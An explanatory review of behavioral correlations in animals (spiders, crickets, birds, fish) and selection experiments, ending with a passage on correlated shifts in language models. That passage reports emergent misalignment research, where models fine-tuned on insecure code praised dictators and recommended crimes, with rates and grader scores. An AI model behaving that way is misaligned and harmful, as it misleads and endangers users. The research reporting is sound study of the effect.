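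An aggressive female's risk of dying unmated depends heavily on how many males she meets. If she attacks 80 percent of her suitors, every attack prevents a mating, and she mates with any male she doesn't attack, her risk is about 1 percent with 20 suitors (0.8²⁰), 11 percent with ten, and 33 percent with five. In the invented example above, voracity stopped being an advantage when this risk reached 25 percent, so the same aggressive female could do better than a gentle one where males were common and worse where they were scarce. The number of male *D. triton* falls sharply soon after the females mature, so late-maturing females probably face the greatest risk.

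In some species, aggression toward males may do females almost no harm. *Sexual Cannibalism*, a study of the wolf spider *Lycosa tarantula*, found that eating males improved several measures of the females' reproduction. Most of the cannibals had already mated, so they did not risk dying as virgins, though they may have lost the benefits of mating again. Springbok mantises can reproduce without mating, and Pollo and colleagues suggest that this may have allowed all their females to become highly aggressive. If so, more and less voracious females would treat males similarly, and a correlation between voracity and aggression toward males would be hard to find.

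A female can also fail to reproduce for reasons other than aggression. Some of the virgin raft spiders in Fisher and Price's study laid unfertilized eggs and guarded them, which made the spiders unattractive to males. To show that aggression reduces the number of offspring a female has, researchers would need to compare aggressive and gentle females that meet the same number of males and are free to mate.

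### Male crickets that attack females

*Intrasexual aggression reduces mating success in field crickets* (Tinsley and Bailey, 2023) reports what looks like a clearer cost, in males. Tinsley and Bailey paired each of 124 male *Teleogryllus oceanicus* with three other males on successive days and recorded any fights. They then offered 96 of these males up to three virgin females each, one at a time, until the male mated. Unexpectedly, 14 males attacked at least one female. Only three of the 14 mated, compared with 77 of the 82 males that attacked none.

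The design exaggerates this difference somewhat, because a male that mated with his first female met no others, while one that never mated met three and so had more chances to be aggressive. But the extra chances can't explain most of the difference. Of the 80 males that mated, only three (4 percent) attacked a female, and all but one met at most two females. If unsuccessful males had attacked at the same rate per female, no more than about 11 percent of them would have done so over three trials, but 11 of 16 (69 percent) did. It is still unclear whether the aggression or the failure to mate came first. Female crickets mount only the males they accept, so some males may have become aggressive because females had refused them.

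Aggression toward females does not seem to be part of a syndrome in these crickets. Males that fought more with other males were no more likely to attack females, and aggression toward males had negligible repeatability. Tinsley and Bailey still regard the attacks as possible spillover, arguing that the term requires only that a behavior that evolved for one context appears in another where it is harmful. A species could then show spillover even if its individuals don't differ consistently. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it removes the prediction that researchers have tested in spiders and mantises. Under this definition, the positive result in *D. triton* and the negative one in the raft spider are both weak evidence about whether spillover occurs.

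Limited information may also explain the crickets' behavior better than genetic constraint does. Tinsley and Bailey reared the males alone, and the only adults they had met before the mating trials were rivals. Such a male might behave as if rivals were common and females rare. Tinsley and Bailey doubt that males simply mistake females for rivals, because the sexes differ clearly in their scents and signals. But a male that attacks before he has fully assessed the other cricket may gain more against rivals than he loses with females. Occasionally attacking a female could then be part of the best available strategy, as in the models of noisy cues. Males that had already met females should attack them less often, which researchers could test by varying which crickets the males meet before the trials.

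## Can the same aggression be costly in one context and favored in another?

Western bluebirds, *Sialia mexicana*, nest in holes they cannot dig themselves. Males have to compete for these scarce sites and also feed their mates and young. Renée Duckworth's studies support both the constraint account and the adaptive account, because aggression seems to help males with some of these tasks and hinder them with others.

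In *Behavioral correlations across breeding contexts* (2006), Duckworth experimentally measured males' aggression in nest defense and in competition with other males. The males that defended their nests most intensely fledged the fewest young, even though nest defense should protect the young. Duckworth's explanation is that these males were also more aggressive toward rivals, and that such males brought their mates less food during incubation. This disrupted incubation, presumably because the females had to leave the eggs to feed, and fewer young fledged.

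A male could make up for this loss by fathering young in other nests. Duckworth counted these offspring too, but aggressive males gained no extra ones. Duckworth concludes that something constrains plasticity in aggression, but leaves open why high aggression persists.

This is stronger evidence of a harmful carryover than most of the spider studies provide, because it includes both the number of offspring and the behavior that reduces it. But Duckworth did not change the males' aggression. Aggressive males also win the preferred territories, according to *Duke study examines bluebird evolution* (2006), and those territories may attract more rivals. Some males may therefore have neglected their mates because they had more intruders to fight, rather than because they were more aggressive by nature.

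### Aggression and dispersal

Aggression may persist because it helps males that disperse (breed away from where they hatched). In *Evolution of Genetic Integration between Dispersal and Colonization Ability in a Bird*, Duckworth and Kruuk (2009) used a multigenerational bluebird pedigree and records of lifetime fitness, and found a significant genetic correlation between aggression and dispersal. According to BIO5's research profile *Renee A Duckworth*, populations at the edge of the species' expanding range are highly aggressive. A newly arrived male has to win a nest site, so aggression should help him more than it helps a male that settles near home.

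Aggression can then be part of a favored combination and a costly one at the same time. Suppose that one extra standard deviation of aggression lowers a male's relative fitness by 0.1 on average, because he feeds his mate less. Suppose also that correlational selection favors aggression together with dispersal, with a cross term of 0.2. The total effect of the extra aggression is

−0.1 + 0.2d

where d is the male's tendency to disperse, in standard deviations from the average. For a male with d = 1, aggression raises fitness by 0.1. For a male with d = −1, it lowers fitness by 0.3. Direct selection would reduce the average level of aggression in this population while strengthening its correlation with dispersal. A researcher who measured only aggression and breeding success would find the cost and miss the favored combination.

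Such selection or a pleiotropic gene could have produced the genetic correlation in bluebirds. Alternatively, moving to a new place may make birds aggressive. In *Unravelling the causes and consequences of dispersal syndromes in a wild passerine*, Nicolaus, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in pied flycatchers, which also compete for nest holes. They moved 23 breeding pairs to newly created nest-box areas in the Netherlands and released six control pairs at their original boxes. To measure aggression, they placed a stuffed great tit, a competitor for nest sites, on each pair's box and counted the birds' aggressive calls.

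Before the move, the moved birds had been no more aggressive than the controls. Afterwards the controls became less aggressive, while the moved birds largely kept up their calling. The estimated effect of the move was 44 calls per minute, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 88. The estimate is imprecise because the team could retest only 32 moved birds and ten controls. Still, it fits their observation that birds nobody had moved called less in later years than in their first breeding season in the area. High aggression in these flycatchers seems to result from dispersal.

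The genetic correlation in bluebirds could arise in the same way if the tendency to disperse runs in families. Moving bluebirds experimentally would help settle the question.

Duckworth and Kruuk also tested whether bluebirds benefit from being flexible in their aggression. Birds adjusted their aggression slightly to match their mates', but this had no detectable effect on fitness. Duckworth and Kruuk suggest that limited flexibility may allow selection to combine aggression with less flexible traits, such as dispersal. This fits Duckworth's later argument that animals that cannot easily switch behavior do best by specializing.

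### Is a hormone the link?

Testosterone, one of the androgens, a group of hormones that affect male reproduction, is an obvious candidate for linking aggression to other behavior. If androgens in the blood controlled both aggression and mating behavior, a male bluebird could not stay aggressive all season without also keeping up behavior that is useful only while he is seeking mates.

Duckworth and Sockman tested this idea in *Proximate mechanisms of behavioural inflexibility* (2012). Androgen levels were closely related to the males' mating behavior but unrelated to their aggression toward other bluebirds or other species. Circulating androgens are therefore unlikely to explain why some males are consistently more aggressive than others, as Duckworth had suspected. Males could still differ in how strongly their brains respond to the same hormone level.

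Hormones may also act before hatching. Science News' *Bluebird moms inadvertently fuel wars between species* describes experiments in which females harassed by other species competing for nest holes tended to lay eggs high in testosterone. Sons from these eggs grew up especially aggressive and likely to breed far from their parents. Testosterone could therefore link aggression to dispersal during development, even though adult testosterone levels do not predict aggression.

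The effect of a mother's egg hormones on her sons' aggression is consistent with both constraint and adaptation. An adult male cannot change the hormones he was exposed to in the egg, so his aggression may be hard to adjust when he has a mate to feed. But where nest holes are scarce, a mother may benefit from producing sons that leave and fight for sites elsewhere. A mother's hormones could also make brothers alike, which complicates the genetic evidence.

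Evidence from females of other species suggests a closer link between testosterone and aggression. In tree swallows, implants that raised testosterone made females more aggressive and reduced their incubation. Among female juncos, more aggressive birds produce more testosterone after an injection that stimulates its release. However, natural differences among females may be smaller than those the implants produced, or have other causes.

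### Winning a nest and raising chicks

Female tree swallows, *Tachycineta bicolor*, fight each other for nest holes, which they need to breed. Kimberly Rosvall's doctoral thesis, *Costs and Benefits of Intrasexual Aggression in Females*, reports an experiment that varied the availability of nest sites. More aggressive females were more likely to get a nest box.

In *Cost of Female Intrasexual Aggression in Terms of Offspring Quality*, Rosvall (2011) then looked for a cost among females that had succeeded. In each of 65 nests in Pennsylvania, Rosvall swapped about half the chicks with chicks from other nests the day after hatching. To score aggression, Rosvall placed a live caged female in front of the nest box for five minutes and counted the five-second intervals in which the resident attacked or threatened her. Aggressive females laid as many eggs as others, but the chicks they hatched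 and reared themselves were lighter at 12 days old, which predicts lower survival in this species.

Rosvall found that swapped chicks were not light, whether they had hatched from aggressive females' eggs and grown up in other nests or had been fostered by aggressive females. This counts against the idea that aggressive females simply pass on genes for small size, and against the idea that they have poor territories or feed all chicks badly. The likeliest explanation is that aggressive mothers give slightly worse care both before and after hatching, and that only chicks exposed to both show a measurable loss.

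Observations of feeding at 36 nests gave mixed support to this explanation. At one site, more aggressive females made a smaller share of the feeding visits (a correlation of −0.51 across 22 nests). At another site three kilometers away, the correlation was 0.50 across 14 nests, but not statistically significant. Birds move regularly between the sites, so genetic differences are unlikely to explain the contrast. The trade-off between fighting and feeding probably depends on local conditions, such as food or the number of competitors.

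Whether aggression is costly for these swallows depends on which part of breeding we measure. The following numbers are invented, but the comparison they illustrate also applies to the bluebirds.

| Type of female | Chance of getting a nest | Surviving young if she does | Average surviving young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Always aggressive | 80% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Aggressive toward rivals, then gentle while caring for young | 80% | 5 | 4.0 |

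Among females with nests, aggressive ones raise one fewer surviving young on average, but among all females, including those without nests, they average 0.7 more. If nest boxes became plentiful enough for every female to get one, aggressive females would do worse, averaging 4 surviving young against 5 for the others.

Defenders of the adaptive account can also point out that the aggressive type does better than the gentle one, while defenders of the constraint account can point out that it does worse than a flexible one. Both would be right if the flexible female could exist and changing her behavior had no disadvantages for her.

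### Do flexible females do better?

In *Scope and adaptive value of modulating aggression over breeding stages*, George, Weber and Rosvall (2024) looked for such females among tree swallows in Indiana. They tested each female with a decoy shortly after she had claimed a nest box, again early in incubation, and again when she had young chicks. The data cover 101 breeding attempts in 2018 and 2020. The team expected females to become less aggressive over the season, and those whose aggression decreased most to breed most successfully.

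Average aggression fell at each stage, but females differed in how they changed. Lasting differences among females explained 37 percent of the variation in aggression across the season, compared with 75 percent within a single stage in Rosvall's earlier work. If the two figures are comparable, females' typical aggression in one stage has a correlation of about 0.5 (0.37/0.75) with their typical aggression in another, which leaves considerable room for adjustment. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different populations.

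Statistical clustering divided the females into four types. In two of them, totaling 52 females, aggression fell over the season, with the larger drop before incubation in one type and after it in the other. Another 33 females changed little and were never very aggressive. The remaining 16 started out highly aggressive, became much less so during incubation, and became more aggressive again when they had chicks.

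Contrary to the prediction, the females whose aggression fell steadily did no better than those that hardly changed. The 16 most changeable females seemed to do worst. They weighed less than average, tended to hatch fewer of their eggs, and only three of them returned the next year, compared with about half of the others. But after correction for the number of tests, the four types did not differ significantly overall in any measure of success. It is also unclear whether large changes in behavior wear a female out or whether a female in poor condition is unable to keep up her aggression while incubating.

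These results give little support to the idea that flexible females have an advantage, but the study could have missed one. It included only females that kept a nest until their chicks hatched, so it could not measure how much early aggression helps females win a box. The team had also removed an egg or chick from 81 of the 101 nests for other research. The analysis accounted for this, but a smaller brood is easier to feed, so staying aggressive may have done less harm. This could be one reason why, unlike in Pennsylvania, mothers that were aggressive while rearing chicks did not have lighter chicks.

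None of the four types was highly aggressive throughout the season. Such females may be rare because females cannot stay highly aggressive for that long, or they may have lost their nests before the team could include them. If they lose their nests more often, the study left out the females that inflexibility harms most.

### Harsh years and easy years

The effect of aggression can also change from one year to the next. Cain and Ketterson (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Competitive Traits in Females*, studied dark-eyed juncos, *Junco hyemalis*, in Virginia. To measure aggression, they placed a caged female near each nest for ten minutes during incubation, testing 17 females in 2009 and 14 in 2010. More aggressive females spent less time keeping their chicks warm but brought them food more often. A female cannot do both at once, so aggressive mothers may provide a different kind of care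 rather than less care. If the study had measured only the time spent warming chicks, aggression would have seemed to reduce care.

The 2009 season was cool and wet, predators were common, and only 26 of 106 nesting attempts in the population succeeded. Females that stayed close to the intruder laid larger eggs that year and were more likely to fledge young. In 2010, when 37 of 81 attempts succeeded, females that spent longer attacking the intruder had lighter hatchlings.

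The evidence for a benefit in 2009 is limited because only five of the 17 tested females fledged any young. The evidence for a cost in 2010 is even weaker. The difference in chick weight disappeared by the third day after hatching, and 12 of the 14 females fledged young, leaving too few failures to test whether aggression affected success.

Aggressive female juncos may have done well in 2009 because they drove off nest predators, rather than because they fought rivals. *Two sides of the same coin* reports that females that were more aggressive toward a female intruder were also more aggressive toward a simulated predator. Small mammals cause most nest failures in this species. If defending nests helped the females, a mechanism that prevented the two kinds of aggression from evolving separately would have been harmless or even useful that year. It could become harmful in a year with few predators,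 when the females would still spend time and energy fighting rivals.

The flycatchers provide clearer evidence that selection can reverse. Nicolaus and colleagues compared the number of young fledged from 178 successful nests, 35 of them in newly created areas. In those areas, parents one standard deviation more aggressive than average fledged about 15 percent more young in 2017 and about 17 percent fewer in 2018. Aggression made little difference in the long-established areas. Caterpillars, an important food, were nearly six times as abundant in 2018, so more aggressive parents may fledge more young when food is scarce. But many other conditions could have differed between the two years.

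Selection on aggression in the new areas would be close to zero when averaged over both years. A flycatcher that was equally aggressive in each year would gain in one about what it lost in the other, while one that adjusted to the conditions could do well in both. The birds seem to have some flexibility, since lasting differences among individuals explained 27 percent of the variation in calling within a year but only 14 percent across years.

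## Do the correlations come apart when populations diverge or experimenters intervene?

The adaptive account predicts that correlations between behaviors vary with the environment. An early test of this prediction used sticklebacks, because some populations live with predatory fish and others do not.

### Sticklebacks and predators

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Behavioral Syndromes*, Bell describes a comparison of two stickleback populations published in 2005. Boldness was the time a fish spent eating when at risk from a predator, and aggression was its tendency to approach and attack another stickleback. In the Navarro population, which faced more predators, bolder fish were also more aggressive (a correlation of 0.52 across 29 fish). In the Putah population, the correlation was only 0.13 across 42 fish. A breeding study pointed to a genetic correlation in the Navarro population but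 not in the Putah population. The samples are small, and even if the true correlations were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about 8 percent of the time.

Niels Dingemanse and others found the same pattern on a larger scale in 2007. Aggression, exploration and predator inspection were more tightly correlated in six Welsh populations that had lived with predatory fish than in six that had not.

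Bell and Sih then produced such a correlation experimentally. They tested 136 sticklebacks, exposed them to predation by trout, and retested 60 survivors. The correlation between boldness and aggression rose from 0.13 to 0.46. Control fish showed no significant correlation in either test. Trout were more likely to kill some kinds of stickleback than others, and the survivors became less aggressive. Bell concludes that selection and plasticity both helped create the correlation.

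If a mechanism always linked the two behaviors, they would have been correlated before the trout arrived. But a mechanism that operates only in danger would fit these results. For example, if frightened sticklebacks release a stress hormone that affects both behaviors, and some release more than others, the correlation will appear only after they have met a predator.

Bell also looked for shared genes by measuring gene activity in the brains of fish that had met a predator or fought another stickleback. In preliminary results, only a few genes responded to both events. This is evidence against broad genetic overlap, but one shared gene could be enough to link the behaviors. The genes that respond to an event also may not be the ones that make individuals behave differently from each other.

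Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2020), in *Non-consumptive effects of predation*, tested whether perceiving danger strengthens genetic correlations. They bred fish from two lakes on the Welsh island of Anglesey. Llyn Alaw is a large reservoir that has held predatory fish since 1966, and Cae Mawr is a small pond, dug around 1980, that has none. They split each of 84 families between two treatments. Half the young fish regularly saw a live perch, smelled perch water and fled from a model perch that chased them. The others saw a stone and a moving metal rod. The researchers then tested about 1,040 fish for exploration, shoaling and willingness to inspect a live perch.

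Fish with a genetic tendency to explore also tended to inspect the perch and to shoal. In both populations, these genetic correlations were no stronger among fish raised with perch than among those raised without them. The correlations also did not differ detectably between the populations, although only one had a history of predation.

The wild populations could still differ in their phenotypic correlations, which depend on more than genes. The formula that combines the correlations among and within individuals can also combine genetic and residual correlations, with heritabilities in place of repeatabilities. A behavior's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from additive genetic differences. The residual correlation, r_R, is the correlation between the remaining variation in the two behaviors, which includes the effects of the environment. If both heritabilities are 0.35,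 close to the values in this experiment, and the genetic correlation is 0.5, the phenotypic correlation is 0.18 when r_R is 0 and 0.44 when r_R is 0.4. Two wild populations' phenotypic correlations could therefore differ nearly as much as those of the Navarro and Putah fish without any genetic difference.

In the experiment, residual correlations were no stronger under perceived danger, so something missing from the tanks must explain the pattern in the wild. Dingemanse and colleagues suggest that some wild fish feed alone where it is safe but food is poor, while others join a shoal that takes risks for better food, and that each fish adjusts several behaviors to its way of life. Predators might also kill fish with unusual combinations of behaviors. If those combinations came from upbringing rather than genes, the survivors' offspring would not inherit the resulting correlation.

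One population with predators and one without are too few to rule out genetic differences between the two kinds of population. *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms* (2012) reports that the genetic correlation between average behavior and plasticity varied among stickleback populations, and that the phenotypic correlation predicted it poorly.

Other tests have not confirmed that predators strengthen correlations. In *An experimental test of the effect of predation upon behaviour*, Miller, Samuk and Rennison (2016) kept hybrid sticklebacks for two generations in five pairs of ponds, with trout in one pond of each pair. Fish with more armor around the pelvis swam higher in the water, but trout did not detectably strengthen this correlation. The experiment could easily have missed an effect, because with five pairs of ponds a two-sided version of the test they used cannot give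 a P value below 0.06. *Predation risk and abiotic habitat parameters affect personality traits in extremophile populations* compared six lagoon populations of the fish *Poecilia vivipara*. Boldness and activity were correlated in three, but the strength of the syndromes was unrelated to predation. So correlations vary among fish populations, but it is less certain that predators cause the differences or that the differences are genetic.

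### Four populations of crickets

Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, found evidence for constraint in the field cricket *Gryllus integer*. They estimated a G matrix for each of four populations, from Dunnigan in California, Aguila in Arizona, and Socorro and Las Cruces in New Mexico.

The researchers collected about 50 females at each site and raised their offspring in the laboratory. They then mated males with randomly chosen females from the same population, giving some males several mates. This produced half-siblings, which provide better genetic evidence than full siblings because they have different mothers. The researchers repeated this for another generation and tested 946 crickets in all.

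In three tests, the team measured how long each cricket took to leave a shelter after a disturbance, how it moved around an empty arena, and how it moved on paper soaked in the diluted droppings of geckos that had eaten crickets. The tests gave seven measures, so each population's matrix contained seven variances and 21 covariances.

We can picture a G matrix as a cloud of points with one dimension for each trait. The longest axis of the cloud, called gmax, is the combination of traits with the most genetic variation, and populations evolve most easily in that direction. To compare two populations, the team calculated the correlation between their gmax axes, which is 1 if the axes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

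The four populations shared three axes, which together accounted for more than 90 percent of the genetic variation. In two of the six pairs of populations, the longest axes were significantly aligned, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.77. The populations had also diverged in their average behavior, mainly in a direction close to one of the shared axes (0.85). Royauté and colleagues conclude that genes with effects on several behaviors have channeled the populations' evolution. They consider the same selection at every site a possible but unlikely explanation, because the sites are up to 1,569 kilometers apart and differ in climate, predators and parasites.

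The comparison of axes is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Nearly all the weight in the three shared axes falls on three of the seven measures (the time to leave the shelter and the distances covered in the two arenas). Any three perpendicular axes built from the same three measures span the same space, so the result mainly shows that these measures had most of the genetic variance in every population. That may partly reflect the units, since the team analyzed the other four measures on logarithmic scales.

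The team judged alignment by comparing it with that of random directions in seven dimensions, where a correlation of 0.77 would be unusual. In three dimensions, two random directions have a correlation of at least 0.77 almost a quarter of the time, so chance would produce about one or two such pairs out of six. A random direction would also have a correlation of at least 0.85 with one of the three shared axes about 45 percent of the time. Las Cruces was not closely aligned with any other population (correlations of 0.23 to 0.38), not even with Socorro, about 200 kilometers away.

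The result from the generations of random mating is harder to dismiss. If selection had built the correlations from unlinked genes, random mating should have halved them in each generation. The average genetic correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.36 in one laboratory generation and 0.38 in the next, whereas halving would have reduced it to 0.18. On the team's scale, this is moderate evidence against halving. Random error inflates an average that ignores signs, and the last generation was the smallest, with 163 crickets, so the true correlations may have fallen somewhat. The experiment also had no replicate lines, and Royauté and colleagues do not consider the result conclusive by itself.

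Still, linkage disequilibrium between unlinked genes is unlikely to explain most of the correlation in these crickets. This leaves pleiotropy or close linkage, either of which could slow independent change in the behaviors. The low average autonomy (0.47 to 0.61 before any correction) also suggests such a constraint. But selection may have helped create the genetic links, since it can produce pleiotropy as well as linkage disequilibrium. Royauté and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint hypothesis concerns the molecular mechanism and leaves the role of selection open.

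In a later preprint, *Sex-specific behavioral syndromes allow the independent evolution of behavioral dimorphism*, Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2021) report that the genetic link between boldness and activity in this species also differs strongly between the sexes. How quickly males leave a shelter is genetically independent of how quickly females do. Since males and females share nearly all their genes, a link that holds in only one sex is not an unavoidable effect of those genes. Something must modify it, perhaps a hormone, as testosterone does in anole lizards. But male activity was strongly genetically correlated with how quickly females left the shelter, so selection on males could still change how females behave.

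### Average behavior and predictability

Horváth, Garamszegi and Herczeg (2023), in *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations*, tested across many species whether an animal's average behavior is correlated with its predictability, meaning how little it varies around that average when conditions stay the same. This is not a behavioral syndrome in the usual sense, because both quantities describe the same behavior, but a similar argument about general constraints applies. If one mechanism made active or bold animals more predictable, the correlation should have the same sign in most species.

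Horváth and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from 58 studies of 44 species, including only animals with at least six measurements. Of the 93 correlations they calculated, 66 percent were significant, but some were positive and others negative, and the average was close to zero. For example, hermit crabs that come out of their shells quickly after a disturbance are more predictable than slower ones, whereas bolder Namibian rock agamas are less predictable than shyer ones. Ignoring signs, the average correlation was about 0.52, compared with 0.13 expected by chance.

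Horváth and colleagues reject the hypothesis of a general constraint and suggest that local selection produced the correlations. The 95 percent interval for the average correlation runs from about −0.51 to 0.42, which rules out a strong link common to all these animals but not a moderate one. The role of selection is more speculative, since the analysis included no measurements of fitness. Different mechanisms in different groups of animals could also produce correlations with different signs. For risk-taking, relatedness among species accounted for about 59 percent of the differences between correlations, as we would expect if close relatives shared a mechanism. But close relatives might also share a way of life, and the evolutionary tree in the analysis was only approximate.

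### Permanent and slow constraints

A genetic correlation that is strong in one population and absent in another can change, but the change may have taken a long time. Suppose selection favors gene variants that weaken a pleiotropic link, but they spread so slowly that the correlation shrinks by 0.1 percent of its value per generation. A correlation of 0.6 would still be 0.58 after 30 generations, roughly as long as the Llyn Alaw sticklebacks had lived with introduced predators. It would fall to 0.3 after about 700 generations and be close to zero after 5,000.

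A biologist might compare this population with one that separated from it 5,000 generations ago and kept the original correlation. The correlation could have slowed adaptation for hundreds of generations before it disappeared from this population, so the difference between the populations wouldn't show that the two behaviors were always free to evolve separately.

The correlation in Bell and Sih's experiment appeared within one generation, but that does not settle this question. It shows that a phenotypic correlation can change quickly, partly because individuals change their behavior, but the inherited part may change much more slowly. To tell how hard a genetic correlation is to break, researchers need to know how strongly and for how long selection opposed it. They rarely know either for wild populations, but they can control both in a breeding experiment.

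### Breeding for one behavior

Most breeding experiments on syndromes have selected for one behavior and recorded what else changed. The best-known used great tits, which are small woodland birds. *Epigenetics of Animal Personality* describes how researchers in the Netherlands scored young birds from 0 to 20 for exploration. A bird earned up to 10 points for quickly visiting artificial trees in an unfamiliar room, and up to 10 for approaching and pecking two new objects in its cage, a Pink Panther model and a small battery. The researchers then bred fast and slow explorers separately, pairing each bird with another of its own type.

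*Realized heritability of personalities in the great tit* reports that the realized heritability of exploration was 54 percent over four generations. Realized heritability is the response to selection divided by the difference between the chosen parents' average and their generation's average. If the parents scored 4 points above average, their offspring would score about 2.2 points above it.

Oers, de Jong and colleagues (2004), in *Genetic correlations of avian personality traits*, combined this experiment with another that selected for risk-taking. Two such experiments make it possible to estimate the genetic correlation between the traits without knowing exactly how strong selection was. By the response equation, selection on trait 1 alone changes it by G₁₁β₁ and changes trait 2 by G₁₂β₁. Selection on trait 2 alone changes it by G₂₂β₂ and changes trait 1 by G₁₂β₂. If we multiply the two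 correlated responses and divide by the product of the two direct responses, the selection strengths cancel:

(G₁₂β₁ × G₁₂β₂) / (G₁₁β₁ × G₂₂β₂) = G₁₂² / (G₁₁G₂₂) = r_G²

Suppose selection on exploration raises exploration by 2 units and risk-taking by 1, while selection on risk-taking raises risk-taking by 1.5 units and exploration by 1.2. Then r_G² is (1 × 1.2)/(2 × 1.5) = 0.4, so the genetic correlation, r_G, is about 0.63. In the great tits, exploration and risk-taking had a strong genetic correlation.

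In mice, selection on either aggression or nest-building has also revealed a link between the two. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes how mice from a line bred to attack quickly used more material in their nests than mice from a slow-attacking line, and how mice from a line bred for nest-building were more aggressive than mice from a line bred against it.

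Oswald, Singer and Robison (2013), in *The Quantitative Genetic Architecture of the Bold-Shy Continuum in Zebrafish, Danio rerio*, selected zebrafish for how much time they spent at the front of the tank, near a human observer. In each generation, they bred a high line from the five males and five females with the highest scores and a low line from the five males and five females with the lowest. They ran the experiment twice. Both times, after two generations, fish in the high line also swam nearer the surface and started feeding sooner than fish in the low line. The genetic correlations among the three behaviors ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 in absolute value.

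The three behaviors may all have reflected fear of people, because the observer stood half a meter from the tank in every test. But the lines also differed when the fish entered an unfamiliar tank and the observer watched from behind a blind. Fish from the low line were more likely to freeze, and those that moved were less active. An hour later, most of these differences had disappeared.

A correlated response can come from either pleiotropy or linkage disequilibrium. The zebrafish strain had lived in the laboratory for more than 30 generations. With random mating, any associations between unlinked genes that the fish had brought from the wild would have shrunk to less than a billionth of their original size. The correlations therefore probably depend on pleiotropy or close linkage, although small laboratory populations can also acquire new associations by chance. In other work on the same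 lines, Oswald and colleagues found that genes involved in producing and detecting stress hormones were more active in the shy fish, which suggests a possible shared mechanism.

Researchers also bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for high or low fear of humans, but *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour* reports relatively small effects on the birds' social behavior, foraging and exploration. However, the genetic correlations between fear and other behaviors are uncertain. *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl* estimates a correlation of 0.60 (standard error 0.34) between fear score and one measure of foraging, and correlations close to zero for some measures of movement in an open arena. Fear of humans also had a heritability of only 0.17, so selection on it should change correlated behaviors slowly.

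### Breeding against a correlation

A stricter test is to select for the trait combination that the correlation makes rare. A genetic correlation of 0.85 should reduce the response by 85 percent but not stop it, according to Via and Lande's 1 − r rule for change in opposite directions.

In an experiment reported in 2011, Jeffrey Conner and colleagues selected wild radish for the relative lengths of two parts of the flower, the tube formed by the petals and the stalks that carry the pollen. Pleiotropy gives these lengths a genetic correlation of about 0.85. Even so, they evolved in opposite directions, and in one replicate the difference between them grew by six standard deviations in nine generations. The correlation constrained evolution, making the response much slower than it would otherwise have been, but strong selection still overcame it quickly.

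Experiments on the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* show that the strength of a correlation is not enough to predict how hard it is to break. The eyespots on the butterfly's wings tend to be large or small together because they develop in the same way. In 2002 Patrícia Beldade, Kees Koops and Paul Brakefield reported that selection could enlarge one eyespot while shrinking another. Cerisse Allen and colleagues later compared selection on eyespot size with selection on eyespot color, two traits with similarly strong correlations between eyespots. Size again responded in every direction, but selection could hardly make the colors of two eyespots diverge.

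The reason is probably how the eyespots develop. Their size depends partly on signals from the center of each eyespot, which can vary between eyespots, while their color depends more on how the whole wing responds to those signals. Similarly, two behaviors with a genetic correlation of 0.8 might be easy to separate if individual tissues can change their sensitivity to a shared hormone, but very hard if both behaviors depend on the same brain circuit.

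No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on a behavioral syndrome. Dochtermann and Dingemanse have proposed one, which would breed from animals that are aggressive but shy. Great tits and zebrafish are obvious candidates because researchers have already bred both successfully for behavior.

One difficulty is finding enough suitable parents. In the zebrafish, time near the observer and speed of feeding had a phenotypic correlation of 0.56. If the scores are normally distributed, only about one fish in 400 would be at least one standard deviation above average in time near the observer and at least one below average in feeding speed, compared with one in 40 if the two were uncorrelated. Breeders could accept less extreme fish, but selection would be weaker and the experiment would need more generations. They would also have to test each fish several times, because a fish that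 looks bold but slow to feed on one day may only have been less hungry than usual.

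## What changes together when a language model is trained on one behavior?

Breeders of great tits and zebrafish selected for one behavior and recorded what else changed. AI researchers do something similar with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model predicts text piece by piece, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters on an enormous amount of text to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts what comes next. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any of these steps can also cause a correlated shift, a change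 in behavior that the developers were not training.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known correlated shift in 2025. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they fine-tuned well-behaved models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

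They counted 20 percent of answers as misaligned on one set of eight questions and 6 percent on another set of 48. The lower figure is the better guide because the team fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards for their interesting answers (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly did not cause it either when the examples presented the code as material for a security course. The misalignment therefore seems to have depended on whether the assistant in the examples was helping a teacher or giving a user code with hidden flaws, rather than on the flawed code itself.

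The second comparison does not always give this result. In Nadaf's own tests, Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after fine-tuning on the course version. The effect is weak in this model, which makes a difference hard to detect, but the result shows that the control is not equally informative in every model.

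Newer models can shift too. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on the same data and asked each the eight questions 30 times. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
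| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

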